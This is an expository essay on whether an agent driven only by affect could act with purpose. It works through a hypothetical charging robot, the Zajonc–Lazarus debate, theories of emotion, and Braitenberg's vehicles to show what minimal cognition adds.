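# Emotion without cognition: whether an agent driven only by affect could act with purpose, and what minimal cognition adds

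## The question and its terms

In psychology and artificial intelligence, *affect* is the general term for emotions, drives and moods, which are states that evaluate things as good or bad for an agent and so start, steer or stop its behaviour. *Cognition*, in its broad use, means acquiring, storing and using information about how things are or would be. For example, fear of a dog is affect, and knowing that the dog is on a chain is cognition. People and other animals normally have both, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes to their behaviour. One way to separate them is to imagine an agent with affect but no cognition and ask whether anything it did would count as purposeful. If the answer is no, or only partly yes, the next question is how much cognition would change it.

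### The thought experiment

A small, hypothetical wheeled robot runs on a battery in a yard where a lamp hangs over a charging plate. Four internal states control its motors. Hunger rises as the battery runs down and makes the robot turn more sharply towards light. Fear rises suddenly when something large and dark moves nearby, and makes the robot reverse quickly. Frustration builds while hunger is high and the front bumper is pressed against something, and it makes the steering more erratic. Pleasure occurs while the battery is charging, and it keeps the robot still.

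This version of the robot keeps no memory of particular events, such as yesterday's visit to the lamp, and it cannot predict, reason or plan. Frustration carries over from one moment to the next, but only as a level, with no record of what went wrong. Such an agent is *reactive*, meaning that its present input and internal state determine every movement, without any comparison of possible futures.

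On an ordinary day the robot copes well. As its battery drains, its hunger rises and it heads for the lamp. If a plank blocks the way, the bumper stays pressed, frustration builds, and the robot makes wider turns, blundering about until it gets past. It stops on the plate, charges, and rolls off when the battery is full. Someone watching would probably say that it had gone to get power.

The robot can fail when the yard changes. If someone cuts the current to the plate but leaves the lamp on, the robot returns to the lamp whenever hunger is high, until its battery is flat. If a tall screen hides the lamp, the robot has nothing to steer by, even if it has charged at that spot a hundred times. If a dark sheet flaps beside the plate, the robot may stay at the distance where hunger and fear cancel out and keep losing charge.

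The story assumes that a state can be fear without any prior judgement of danger, which some psychologists deny. Its emotion words refer only to the role these states play in controlling behaviour, so whether the robot would feel anything is a separate question.

### Belief-like and desire-like states

Anyone can label a number in a robot "hunger", so the label needs a criterion. In *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman (2001) proposed identifying affective states by their function, whatever mechanism performs it. They argued that a definition built on familiar examples such as desiring and enjoying would tie affect to creatures made much like people, and could rule out fear or hunger in insects.

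Scheutz and Sloman's argument starts from the fact that a representation can fail to match the world, and that an agent can sometimes detect the mismatch. A state is *belief-like* if detecting a mismatch tends to make the agent change the representation to fit the world, and *desire-like* if it tends to make the agent change the world to fit the representation. A room thermostat has something like each. If the room is at 20 degrees and the thermometer shows 18, the reading has to change. If the dial is set to 21, the setting stays the same and the heating comes on. For Scheutz and Sloman, affective states are the desire-like ones. They initiate, evaluate and regulate behaviour, whereas belief-like states hold information that may or may not influence it.

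Hunger shows where the line runs. An agent's reading of its own energy level is not an affective state, and neither is its reading of where food lies. Write *E* for the energy level and *E\** for the target level. Hunger can then be the gap between them:

*H* = *E\** − *E* when energy is below the target, and zero otherwise.

With a target of 100 and an energy level of 40, *H* is 60. *H* becomes an affective state when it alters what the agent does about food, and Scheutz and Sloman mention two ways to connect it to behaviour. A threshold switches food-seeking on once *H* passes some value, say 50. A continuous gain control makes perceived food more attractive as *H* grows, so that a starving agent changes course for a faint smell that a well-fed one ignores. Energy is a *homeostatic variable*, a quantity that the agent must keep within bounds. An affective state that grows with the gap between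 such a variable and its target is a *drive*. Affective states also have a *valence*, a positive or negative direction. A positive state disposes the agent to continue or repeat what it is doing, and a negative one disposes it to stop or avoid it.

The same information can play both a belief-like and an affective role. Scheutz and Sloman describe an organism that records how often it comes across food. The record is belief-like, but it also works as part of an affective state once it lowers the level of hunger at which the organism starts to search. So an agent without cognition, in the sense that matters for the thought experiment, still has some information. The yard robot, for example, reads its battery and light sensors, but it has no representation of anything absent, including what its own actions would bring about.

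The criterion is broad. Taken literally, it also counts the gap between a thermostat's setting and the room's temperature as a desire-like state, though few people would say a thermostat wants anything. This does little harm when the question is about control, but any evidence that a machine has affective states in this sense is evidence only of a kind of control.

### Three senses of "purposeful"

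People apply the word "purposeful" to at least three different things, and the yard robot does not fare equally well under all of them.

The least demanding sense of "purpose" is self-correction. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is its classic statement. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The essay first defines purposeful behaviour loosely, as behaviour that may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. A clock is not purposeful in this sense because its movement, though orderly, heads for no final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but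 the purpose belongs to whoever fires it. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in its own workings.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the definition was vague, and they tightened it with the engineer's notion of negative feedback. A system has negative feedback when its remaining distance from a goal controls its behaviour so as to reduce that distance. They called only such behaviour "teleological". A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological, because it is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it once it has begun. Feedback can also make errors larger. A machine that chases a moving light and overshoots badly will swing back too hard, overshoot further on the other side, and miss. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

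*Purposive behaviour* is behaviour that persists and corrects itself until it reaches some end state, whatever produces it. For example, a sleeper who gets cold tugs at the blanket and keeps tugging until they are no longer cold. They need not think about where the blanket is.

*Goal-directed action* is a narrower term. The agent must act because it represents that the action leads to an outcome and because it values that outcome now. For example, a woman goes to the kitchen because she thinks there are biscuits in the tin and she wants one. If she is told that the tin is empty, or has just eaten a large dinner, she stays in her chair without first having to make a few disappointing trips. Laboratory tests of goal-directed action in animals rely on the same pattern.

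*Planning* is even more demanding, because the agent must compare sequences of possible actions and their predicted results before it acts. For example, a traveller still at home might weigh an early train with a tight connection against a later direct one. She can reject the early train even if she has never missed the connection.

The 1943 essay does discuss prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues treated the cat's behaviour as a subclass of purposeful feedback behaviour, so on their account purpose does not require prediction. Extrapolating a mouse's path is also different from representing what one's own action will lead to. Their next level of prediction, throwing a stone at a moving target, comes closer to that, because the thrower has to foresee the stone's path as well as the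 target's.

The yard robot could act with purpose in the feedback sense, with hunger as the error signal that the 1943 account requires. But feedback can guide the robot only while signals from the goal reach it. When the lamp is behind the screen, no signals get through, and the robot wanders and may or may not end up on the plate. The robot is not capable of goal-directed action, because it doesn't represent charging as a result of driving to the lamp, so it has no represented outcome to value when it is hungry. It can't plan for the same reason.

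These two refusals follow from how the thought experiment defines the robot, but they are of interest because behaviour does not always reveal the difference. When nothing disturbs them, the robot's trip to the lamp and the woman's trip to the biscuit tin can look alike to an observer. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored an object's internal organisation and considered only its inputs and outputs, whereas the other two senses concern what goes on inside.

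### What a designer could add

Between the yard robot and the traveller lie several smaller additions, which a designer could make one at a time.

1. Learned *cached values*. For each situation the robot keeps a running estimate of how good each action has proved, with no record of what the action leads to. After enough useless trips to the dead plate, approaching that lamp scores low and the robot stops doing it.
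2. Memory of cases. The robot stores single occasions together with how they turned out. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, describes a controller with a memory of this type. Stored episodes that resemble the present situation supply an affective colouring and a leaning towards some general policy, such as approaching or fleeing. The controller receives this as a "hunch" and has no access to the episodes behind it.
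3. Prediction of one action's outcome. The robot now has the information that driving on to this plate brings charge and driving on to that one brings nothing. Present hunger can bear on the outcome itself, and goal-directed action becomes possible.
4. Search over several steps. The robot chains predictions together and compares the chains: round the screen first and then on to the plate, or straight across the yard to a second lamp. This is planning.
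5. Monitoring of its own states. The robot represents that it is hungry, or that its predictions have lately been poor. Borotschnig separates the tracking of needs from representations about having those needs. The hunger signal in the yard robot only tracks. It follows the battery, and nothing else in the robot represents it as hunger.

The order is partly for convenience. A designer could let a robot monitor some of its own states without giving it any search, and Borotschnig's controller stores its episodes without adjusting any learned parameters.

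### Where cognition begins

Researchers do not agree on which of these additions first counts as cognition. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects separate answers from eleven researchers, and the answers differ widely. Richard Byrne, a psychologist, applies the word to all acquisition, storage, retrieval and processing of information, conscious or not. On that usage cached values easily qualify, and the robot's sensor readings arguably do too. Barbara Webb, who works on insects and robots, defines cognition as the ability to use a model of what actions lead to, which puts the boundary at the third or fourth addition. She excludes reflexes, the tracking of anything the animal can currently perceive, simple learned associations, and choice by stored action values. Tim Bayne, a philosopher, requires concepts that the agent can recombine freely and use in the absence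 of the things they stand for. A robot that could predict what a plate would do only while parked in front of it would not meet this requirement.

Cecilia Heyes, another of the eleven, sorts such positions into conservative ones, which reserve the word for something like reasoning, and liberal ones, which extend it to any adaptive information processing that can usefully be modelled as computation. She accepts both and objects only when people switch from one to the other. Lars Chittka, who studies bees, cautions against reading a list of this kind as an evolutionary sequence. It is not clear that simple learning evolved first and that cognitive operations followed in order of complexity, he argues, since the same neural circuits can support both.

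Byrne gives the example of an animal that feels cold. If it represents cold only as an unpleasant sensation, it can learn to avoid the places where it has felt cold. If it represents cold as a point on a scale from very cold to very hot, it can also warm itself by exercise, huddling or a fire, since each would move it along the scale. The animal has more options in the second case, even if the cold is equally unpleasant in both.

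The most liberal positions in the dispute extend cognition to things that are not alive. A droplet of nitrobenzene oil containing oleic anhydride moves under its own power when placed in strongly alkaline water. A reaction on its surface produces molecules that alter the surface tension, and the resulting differences in tension make the surface flow, which propels the droplet. Such droplets follow gradients of acidity, much as bacteria follow gradients of food, and experimenters have steered one along the shortest route through a maze by putting an attractant at the exit. In *Active materials*, McGivern (2019) argued that anyone who treats these materials as minimal models of cognition has to accept them as instances of it, under a very inclusive concept of cognition.

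Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, reject that choice. Their working definition of cognition is a coupling of sensing and movement that serves the system's own needs for survival. Bacteria meet it because their gradient-following links their metabolism to their surroundings, but the droplet does not, because the substance that attracts it does nothing to maintain it. They also contrast droplets with slime moulds. Both leave trails that they afterwards avoid, but a slime mould stops avoiding its trails when no fresh ground remains, and the droplets in the experiments showed no such adjustment. Brancazio and Meyer still think that models without cognition can teach something about it, by showing what a given behaviour does not require. The droplet in the maze, for example, finds the shortest way out without a map.

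Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, uses a computer simulation to make a stronger case for the chemistry. He concedes that the oil itself has no relevant needs, since a drop of oil in water is stable if left alone. He proposes instead that the needs belong to the loop formed by the surface reaction, the flow and the movement. The loop stops without fresh reactants, and its movement carries it towards places where the reaction runs faster. When the reaction's ideal conditions change in the model, the movement changes to match. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to consider the droplet's needs or the reaction's. In either case the droplet falls short of the yard robot, because nothing in it compares a level with a target. Forth, Malinowski and Volpe (2025), in *Towards Animate Droplets*, still regard droplets that process several stimuli and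 respond without outside control as a central challenge for the field.

On the inclusive usage, "emotion without cognition" is nearly a contradiction. *Basal cognition* is a research programme that studies cognition by what it achieves for a living system, with or without neurons, and *Cognition spaces* (2026) applies the term to systems with none. The programme's standard list of cognitive capacities, as Brancazio and Meyer report it, includes valence, so a robot whose hunger keeps its battery charged is already close to cognitive. On Webb's usage, the same robot could acquire cached values, and probably a memory of cases that returned only hunches, and still have no cognition. People who follow different usages can still agree on everything the robot does in the yard.

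## Whether an emotion needs cognition: Zajonc against Lazarus

The yard robot has fear only if fear can occur without a judgement of danger. If every emotion contains a judgement, no agent can have emotions without cognition, and "fear" is a misleading name for one of the robot's motor settings. Two American psychologists, Robert Zajonc and Richard Lazarus, argued about this in print during the 1980s. Zajonc held that people can like or fear a thing before they know what it is, while Lazarus held that an emotion always depends on some grasp of what the situation means for the person who feels it.

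### Zajonc's case

Most psychologists of the 1970s thought that affect came after cognition. On their view, someone who tries a new cheese identifies its features and weighs them up, and likes or dislikes it as a result. In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), Zajonc argued that the liking can come first and that it needs very little information. In his example, a rabbit has to run before it has made sure that the movement beside it is a snake, and it has no time to work out how likely the snake is to attack.

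Zajonc limited his claim to the feelings behind approach and avoidance, setting aside surprise, anger, guilt and shame. He also pointed out that affect can outlast the thoughts that came with it, since people often remember how they felt about a book after forgetting what was in it. But they understood the book when they read it, so such cases don't show that the feeling arose without thought.

The experiments on *mere exposure* are better evidence. People tend to like things more after meeting them repeatedly, even when they barely recognise them or don't recognise them at all. This counts against an older explanation, that people like the things because they enjoy recognising them. Moreland and Zajonc showed people Japanese characters up to 27 times each. Among the characters that people judged unfamiliar, the number of times they had seen a character still correlated with how much they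 liked it, at .43 in one experiment and .50 in another. In a study by William Wilson, people followed a story in one ear while random melodies played in the other. They later recognised the melodies only slightly more often than chance, but they liked them better than melodies they had never heard.

Wilson, by then called Kunst-Wilson, ran a stricter test with Zajonc, reported in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, 1980). They made 20 irregular black octagons and divided them into two sets of ten. Each of the 24 subjects watched one set on a dim screen. Every octagon appeared five times, for a millisecond each time, and the subjects only had to confirm that they had noticed a flash. The subjects then saw ten pairs of octagons, each with one old and one new, for a second per pair. They chose the octagon they liked better and the one they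 thought they had seen before, and rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 3 (sure). Half made the liking choices first.

| Result | Which have you seen before? | Which do you like better? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the old octagon | 48% | 60% |
| Subjects who chose the old octagons more often than not | 5 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Average confidence | 1.60 | 2.29 |

The subjects did no better than guessing, which would be right half of the time, at recognising the octagons they had seen, but they did prefer them. The preference appeared only in choices they felt at least half-sure about. When they said they were guessing about which one they liked, they chose the old one 48 per cent of the time. The liking choices took slightly less time than the recognition choices, 2.76 seconds against 2.97, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that liking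 comes sooner than recognition.

The experiment does show that people can like a shape without consciously recognizing it. Their liking still depends on information, as Zajonc accepted, because they must have distinguished old shapes from new ones outside awareness. To do so, they must have kept a trace of the particular shapes they had seen, since the old octagons differed from the new ones in no other way. The yard robot keeps no such traces, so it could not develop this preference.

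### Lazarus's reply

Liking one octagon a little better than another is a mild reaction, and Lazarus (1984), in *On the primacy of cognition*, asked whether sensory preferences count as emotions. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, Lazarus (1991) based his own account on a distinction between knowledge and *appraisal*. Knowledge is what a person believes about how things are, and appraisal is the person's evaluation of what those facts mean for their own well-being. For example, an employee may know that her firm is closing an office, and become alarmed when she realises that it is hers. Lazarus deliberately took the strongest position available, that an appraisal is enough to produce an emotion and that no emotion occurs without one.

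One of Lazarus's reasons was that emotions have a direction. Without thought, he argued, there would be only general activation, not a specific urge to attack or flee. As far as behaviour goes, the yard robot is a counterexample, because its wiring drives it backwards from a dark shape and forwards to a lamp without any thought. Lazarus also preferred to explain all emotions by appraisal rather than add a second principle for direct chemical effects on the brain. He applied this even to drugs, suggesting that cocaine may make people euphoric by making them feel more powerful and secure.

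Lazarus thought that infants, who seem to be a difficulty for this account, appraise more than psychologists used to suppose. Babies show fear on the "visual cliff", a transparent surface over an apparent drop, only once they have begun to crawl, which suggests that they have to learn what a drop means. When an experimenter restrains their arms, four-month-olds get angry and look at the hand, while seven-month-olds look at the experimenter's face. Three-month-olds seem to show only undifferentiated distress. The evidence for appraisal is therefore weakest for the earliest reactions, which are most like the yard robot's.

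Lazarus thought that appraisals could be quick and made without deliberation. In an experiment that Folkins ran in Lazarus's laboratory, people waited between 30 seconds and several minutes for an electric shock. Those with the shortest wait showed the most stress. Those with three or five minutes had time to reassure themselves, for instance by thinking that an academic researcher would not dare to injure them. Lazarus counted the immediate dread as an appraisal too, though a much simpler one. Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, also allowed for both kinds of appraisal.

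### Does a fast evaluation count as cognition?

Lazarus's own early work shows how much of the dispute is about words. In 1951 he and McCleary gave people electric shocks along with certain nonsense syllables, and later flashed those syllables and others too briefly for people to recognise them reliably. Even when people named the wrong syllable, their skin reacted more strongly to syllables that had come with shocks. As in the octagon experiment, people reacted to something they could not identify. Zajonc concluded that affect needs hardly any cognition, while Lazarus concluded that people can appraise things unconsciously.

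Zajonc and Lazarus could interpret findings about the brain in the same two ways. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux described a direct route from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. The route bypasses the cortex and allows a quick, crude reaction to danger, which slower processing can later cancel. LeDoux wrote that the brain can perform "affective computations" without help from cognitive ones. Lazarus replied that working out whether something is dangerous means evaluating it, and that evaluation is a form of cognition.

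Duncan and Barrett (2007) went further in *Affect is a Form of Cognition* by adopting the psychologist Ulric Neisser's definition of cognition, which is about as broad as Byrne's and so includes affect. Under this definition, an agent with affect but no cognition is impossible, but the thought experiment is unchanged if we describe the agent as one that senses and evaluates without representing outcomes.

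Lazarus was less consistent about what counts as cognition. He wrote that feedback control would be impossible without the ability to take cognizance of what is happening, which implies that a target-seeking torpedo has cognition. But when he considered birds that tell danger from safety through an inherited mechanism, he thought it most sensible to restrict appraisal to evaluations an animal has learned. The yard robot's fear is built in, so under the restricted standard it makes no appraisal and its state is not an emotion. Under the broader standard its state may be an emotion, but the robot has cognition. Lazarus could use either standard to deny that the robot has emotion without cognition, but he could not use both at once.

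Part of the dispute is an empirical question about whether affect or cognition comes first when people see something. Lahteenmaki and colleagues (2015) concluded that people categorise a thing as good or bad only when they are aware of seeing it, and only after recognising what kind of thing it is. This counts against the claim that affect comes first in human vision. It counts less against the cautious version in Zajonc's 1984 reply, that affect and cognition ordinarily work together and affect can sometimes arise without a prior cognitive process. The order matters little for the yard robot because it has no categories to apply before it feels fear.

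### Fear is fear of something

The philosophical form of the objection starts from what an emotion is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes Anthony Kenny's distinction between two kinds of object. The *particular object* of fear is whatever the person is afraid of, such as a dog. The *formal object* is the property the person implicitly ascribes to it, which for fear is danger. It would be hard to understand someone who feared the dog without taking it to be dangerous in any way. If taking it to be dangerous means representing it as dangerous, and doing so counts as cognition, then nothing without cognition can be afraid.

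Some philosophers conclude that emotions are judgements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, Martha Nussbaum analyses anger as a set of beliefs that someone has willingly done significant damage to me or to something close to me, and that it would be right to punish them. If I learn that the damage was an accident, my anger should change or recede. This view explains why people can give reasons for an emotion, such as citing an insulting remark to justify anger, whereas they cannot justify the taste of chocolate.

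A partial reply is that some affective states seem to have no object, since someone can be elated without being elated about anything in particular. Peter Goldie answers that such moods take the whole world as their object, which preserves the argument but leaves the idea of an object with rather little content. Even if moods have no object, the reply does not cover emotions such as fear of a dog, which do.

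In 1884 William James offered a more thorough alternative, proposing that perceiving something exciting directly causes bodily changes, and that the emotion is the feeling of those changes as they occur. On his account, a person meets a bear, trembles, and is afraid in feeling the trembling, with no judgement in between. Walter Cannon objected that the visceral changes in fear and anger are too similar to explain the difference between the two emotions. The yard robot lacks the feeling that James identified with fear, because it reverses when a dark shape comes near but nothing in it registers that it is reversing.

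Jesse Prinz tried to explain how an emotion could be a bodily feeling and still be about something. On his theory, a bodily feeling can represent danger because danger reliably produces it, much as a fuel gauge represents the amount of petrol, so the person does not have to judge anything. Other philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. A visitor standing on a glass floor high above a street may feel afraid while being certain that the glass will hold, just as a straight stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. If emotions were judgements, the visitor would be making two contradictory judgements.

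Stapleton (2011), in *Proper Embodiment*, doubts that Prinz's theory reconciles feeling with appraisal, because contemporary psychologists' appraisal theories already give the body at least as large a role. Her own evidence comes from pain disorders, in which unpleasantness can be separated from other components of a normal pain response. She argues that in some of these cases the person has no representation of a threat, but the unpleasantness alone still guides behaviour, though differently from normal pain. Because Stapleton separates affect from emotion, her argument, if she is right, bears more on how the robot's states control its behaviour than on whether they deserve the name "fear".

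The robot's fear has an object in a weak sense, because the dark shape triggers it and the robot moves away from that shape and not from the lamp. But the robot cannot fear *that* something will happen, because it does not represent states of affairs. It also cannot discover a mistake. When a harmless sheet flaps beside the charging plate, an observer can see that the alarm is false, but the robot has no signal that could correct it.

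### Whether emotion and thought are separate parts

Another objection is that no one could remove cognition and leave emotion behind, because the two are not separate parts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, took this view in *Emotion*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He regarded emotions as varieties of thought, each with its own specialised machinery in the brain. In his example, someone getting sleepy over a problem imagines a rival called Professor Challenger, and the resulting anger keeps them awake. The anger is as much a means of solving the problem as reasoning is. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa has argued from brain research that complex behaviour depends on networks of regions, and that labelling the regions as purely emotional or purely cognitive is a mistake. Stapleton likewise concludes that cognition consists partly of affect.

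These claims concern minds in which emotion and thought have developed together. They make it doubtful that a person's emotions would stay the same if their cognition were removed. They do not rule out an engineered system with a hunger signal and no reasoning, and Minsky thought that an infant's specialised machines interact little with one another.

*Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya 2024) argues that a machine with artificial general intelligence could be angry because it could make the judgement that is essential to anger. Vaidya appeals to emotion regulation to argue that neither a particular feeling nor a particular bodily state is essential. He doesn't think the machine could be in a rage, which he says requires a feeling. He compares his position with that of Cappelen and Dever, who defend an emotional life for large language models and do not make general intelligence a condition.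 Vaidya's machine, which has the judgement and may lack the feeling, is almost the reverse of the yard robot. The robot has states that drive its behaviour but makes no judgements, so on his account it could not be angry at the plank, however long it pushed against it.

### Which emotions the affect-only agent can have

Whether an emotion needs cognition depends largely on the emotion. Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* (2011), compares simple and complex states by what a designer would have to build. A simple hunger needs only the gap between the measured and the desired energy level. A simple fear needs a controller that adds up danger signals over time and makes the agent more inclined to avoid things as the total rises. Scheutz points out that ordinary feedback circuits can produce both states without representations.

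Suppose the yard robot's fear controller adds 10 to its fear level each time it sights a dark shape, and the level falls by a fifth every second. Three sightings one second apart take the level to 10, then 18, then 24.4. Three sightings ten seconds apart never take it much above 11. The robot reacts more strongly to a cluster of sightings, although it has no record of any of them.

Startle is a direct response to a sudden stimulus, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as a reflex, not an emotion. Paul Griffiths groups fear, anger, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust as "affect programs", automatic responses that humans share with related species, and puts other emotions in separate categories. He adds that an everyday word such as "anger" can cover states from more than one category.

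Anger can partly survive without cognition. In Ira Roseman's theory, people appraise an event along five dimensions, including how certain it is and who or what caused it. Anger and regret differ only in the cause, which is another person for anger and oneself for regret. Hope differs from joy because the outcome is still uncertain. The yard robot has no signal for who caused an event or how likely an outcome is, so it cannot have separate states for anger and regret. It has only frustration, which builds the same way whether a child put the plank there or the robot knocked it over.

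Defenders of appraisal also note that one event can produce different emotions, as when losing a job brings relief to one person and dread to another. The robot's responses vary a little in this way, because the same lamp attracts it more when it is hungry. But different events can also produce the same emotion. People may be sad about a death, a divorce, a rejection from medical school or a crashed hard drive, which share no physical feature that a sensor could detect. To respond to all of them as losses, an agent would need some representation of what it had lost.

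Worry about a deadline requires much more. Scheutz lists eleven components that a worry about finishing a grant proposal may include, including the possibility of missing the deadline, the standards that make this a bad outcome, its likely causes, and a set of strategies for coping, such as cancelling meetings. The affect-only agent could feel the displeasure and perhaps something like the urgency. It could not represent the possibility of missing the deadline, because it can't sense a future event, so its displeasure would not be about the proposal.

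Remorse and envy also require cognition. To feel remorse, an agent has to represent something it did and regard it as wrong. To feel envy, it has to compare what someone else has with what it has. If broken stems triggered its fear, the yard robot could back away from a flower bed it had just crushed, but it would also back away from one that another robot had crushed. Neither Zajonc nor Lazarus gives much support to the idea of remorse without cognition. Zajonc left guilt and shame out of his claim, and Lazarus thought that they probably appear much later in childhood than fear, because a child must first understand social approval and disapproval.

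## Two imagined machines: Braitenberg's vehicles and Toda's fungus-eaters

In 1961, the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a machine like the yard robot, a robot miner on a distant planet that he called the fungus-eater. The Italian neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of small self-driving machines in *Vehicles* (1984). Braitenberg began with machines that had no cognition and added it piece by piece, whereas Toda's robot could plan from the start and he gave it emotions later. Both examples raise the suspicion that emotion and purpose exist only in the observer's interpretation.

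### Four ways to wire a vehicle

Most of Braitenberg's early vehicles have a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor-driven wheel on each side at the back. Each sensor is connected either to the wheel on its own side (straight) or to the opposite wheel (crossed). The connections can be excitatory, so that more light makes the wheel turn faster, or inhibitory, so that more light slows it down. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex, which quote Braitenberg at length, describe the four combinations and give his names for them: fear, aggression, love and explorer.

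Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left of a vehicle, so that the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 4. Let each wheel's speed in centimetres per second equal the reading it receives if the connections are excitatory, or 12 minus that reading if they are inhibitory. The vehicle turns towards its slower wheel.

| Vehicle | Connections | Left wheel | Right wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
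| 2a, "fear" | straight, excitatory | 8 | 4 | turns right, away from the lamp |
| 2b, "aggression" | crossed, excitatory | 4 | 8 | turns left, towards the lamp |
| 3a, "love" | straight, inhibitory | 12 − 8 = 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 | turns left, towards the lamp |
| 3b, "explorer" | crossed, inhibitory | 12 − 4 = 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 | turns right, away from the lamp |

If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, a difference of 4 centimetres per second in their speeds turns the vehicle by 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, every second.

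Vehicle 2a slows down as it moves away from the light, so it spends most of its time in dark places, and Braitenberg expected people to call it a coward. But it does not always avoid the light. When the lamp is straight ahead, both sensors give the same reading, so both wheels turn equally fast and 2a drives into the lamp.

Vehicles 2b and 3a move identically at the moment shown in the table, but they differ as they get closer to the lamp. When the readings rise to 11 on the left and 9 on the right, the wheels of 2b turn at 9 and 11, and it speeds up towards a collision. The wheels of 3a turn at 1 and 3, and it stops in front of the lamp when both readings reach 12. Vehicle 3b also slows down near a lamp, but faces away from it. In near darkness, with a reading of 1 on each side, 3b travels at 11 while 2a travels at 1. Vehicle 3b therefore stays near one light for a long time and crosses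 the dark quickly until another light slows it down.

Vehicle 3c has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, and each pair can have its own wiring. Such a vehicle might turn away from hot places and charge at light bulbs, and Braitenberg wrote that anyone watching would have to admit that it had values, and even knowledge. But these values involve little, because nothing in the vehicle compares getting burnt with breaking a hot bulb. Suppose the heat sensors are wired as in 2a and the light sensors as in 2b, and near the bulb both pairs read 8 on the left and 4 on the right. If each wheel adds up its signals, each gets 12, and the vehicle drives straight on.

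All of these vehicles are even more limited than the yard robot, because their present sensor readings alone determine what they do. If someone switches the lamp off while 2b is charging at it, both readings fall to zero and 2b stops. Vehicle 3a, whose motors the light was inhibiting, sets off at full speed. Neither can head for where the lamp was. Hitting lamps also doesn't change how a vehicle approaches the next one, however many it has hit.

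The vehicles also lack hunger, because all their sensors point outwards. The virtual vehicles that Smart built with video game software, described in *Planet Braitenberg* (2020), lack it too. They can have sensors for light, smell, touch and magnetic fields, but Smart gave them none for anything like the internal condition of a body.

Early vehicles easily get stuck in corners, too. Course notes from Brown University, *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, suggest adding randomness, or a timer that interrupts any behaviour that has gone on too long. According to the notes, we might interpret such an interruption in an animal as boredom or frustration. The yard robot's frustration works in much the same way when a plank blocks its path.

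### What the later vehicles add

Braitenberg's later vehicles keep the essential features of the earlier ones, including the wiring for approach and avoidance. The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes what Braitenberg adds in a 1997 review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*. Threshold elements, which switch on only when their combined input is strong enough, give a vehicle some simple logic. It could, for example, charge at a lamp only if the lamp is both bright and cool. A vehicle can also make marks in the sand and respond to them later, which gives it a memory outside its body. Then Braitenberg has people copy the vehicles carelessly and discard any that wreck themselves or leave the laboratory. The surviving designs work, even if nobody understands why.

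Learning begins with an imaginary wire that Braitenberg named *mnemotrix*. It connects the vehicle's elements and conducts better the more often the two elements it joins are active together. Suppose that hot lamps usually hum. After enough encounters, the hum alone activates the heat elements, and the vehicle turns away from a humming lamp that is still cold. It can now respond to heat it isn't sensing, but only when it senses something that has accompanied heat before.

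Another imaginary wire, *ergotrix*, conducts only from one element to another, and it conducts better when the second has repeatedly become active just after the first. If a click comes a second before a lamp heats up, a vehicle with ergotrix can turn away at the click. Mnemotrix would not help, because the click is over before the heat begins. Shalizi compares ergotrix to David Hume's account of causation, in which people who have constantly seen one thing follow another come to expect the second when they see the first.

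With so many elements exciting each other, activity could spread out of control. Braitenberg therefore adds a mechanism that raises every threshold when total activity is high. Only the strongest activity survives, and it moves from one group of linked elements to the next. Shalizi describes this as focused attention and trains of thought. Depending on the details, the mechanism can also make the vehicle's behaviour chaotic, so nobody could predict it far ahead even with a complete wiring diagram.

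Braitenberg next adds circuits that learn to predict what will happen. A vehicle with these circuits can steer toward the place where a moving lamp is about to be, as the cat in the 1943 essay does with the mouse. He connects the circuits to a brain from one of the evolved vehicles, whose survival rules can override them. The vehicle retreats when a survival rule requires it, even if the circuits predict no harm ahead. The last vehicle is also optimistic, which Braitenberg considers useful because optimism tends to fulfil itself.

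Learned associations let a vehicle benefit from experience, but they are not cognition as Barbara Webb uses the term, because they contain no model of what the vehicle's actions lead to. Ergotrix could supply part of such a model if it also joined motor elements to sensors. The vehicle would then record that turning left at a certain wall has led to light. For its action to be goal-directed, the vehicle must also turn left *because* light would follow and light is now worth having. An action is not goal-directed if a prediction merely triggers the old avoidance wiring sooner, as the click does.

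### Working backwards from behaviour

Braitenberg drew a general lesson from his vehicles, the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, an introduction to a simulator written in Lisp, the law means that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. The wheel speeds in the table give a small example. Someone who briefly filmed 2a and 3b beside the lamp would see them make the same turn at the same speed, although their wiring differs in both respects.

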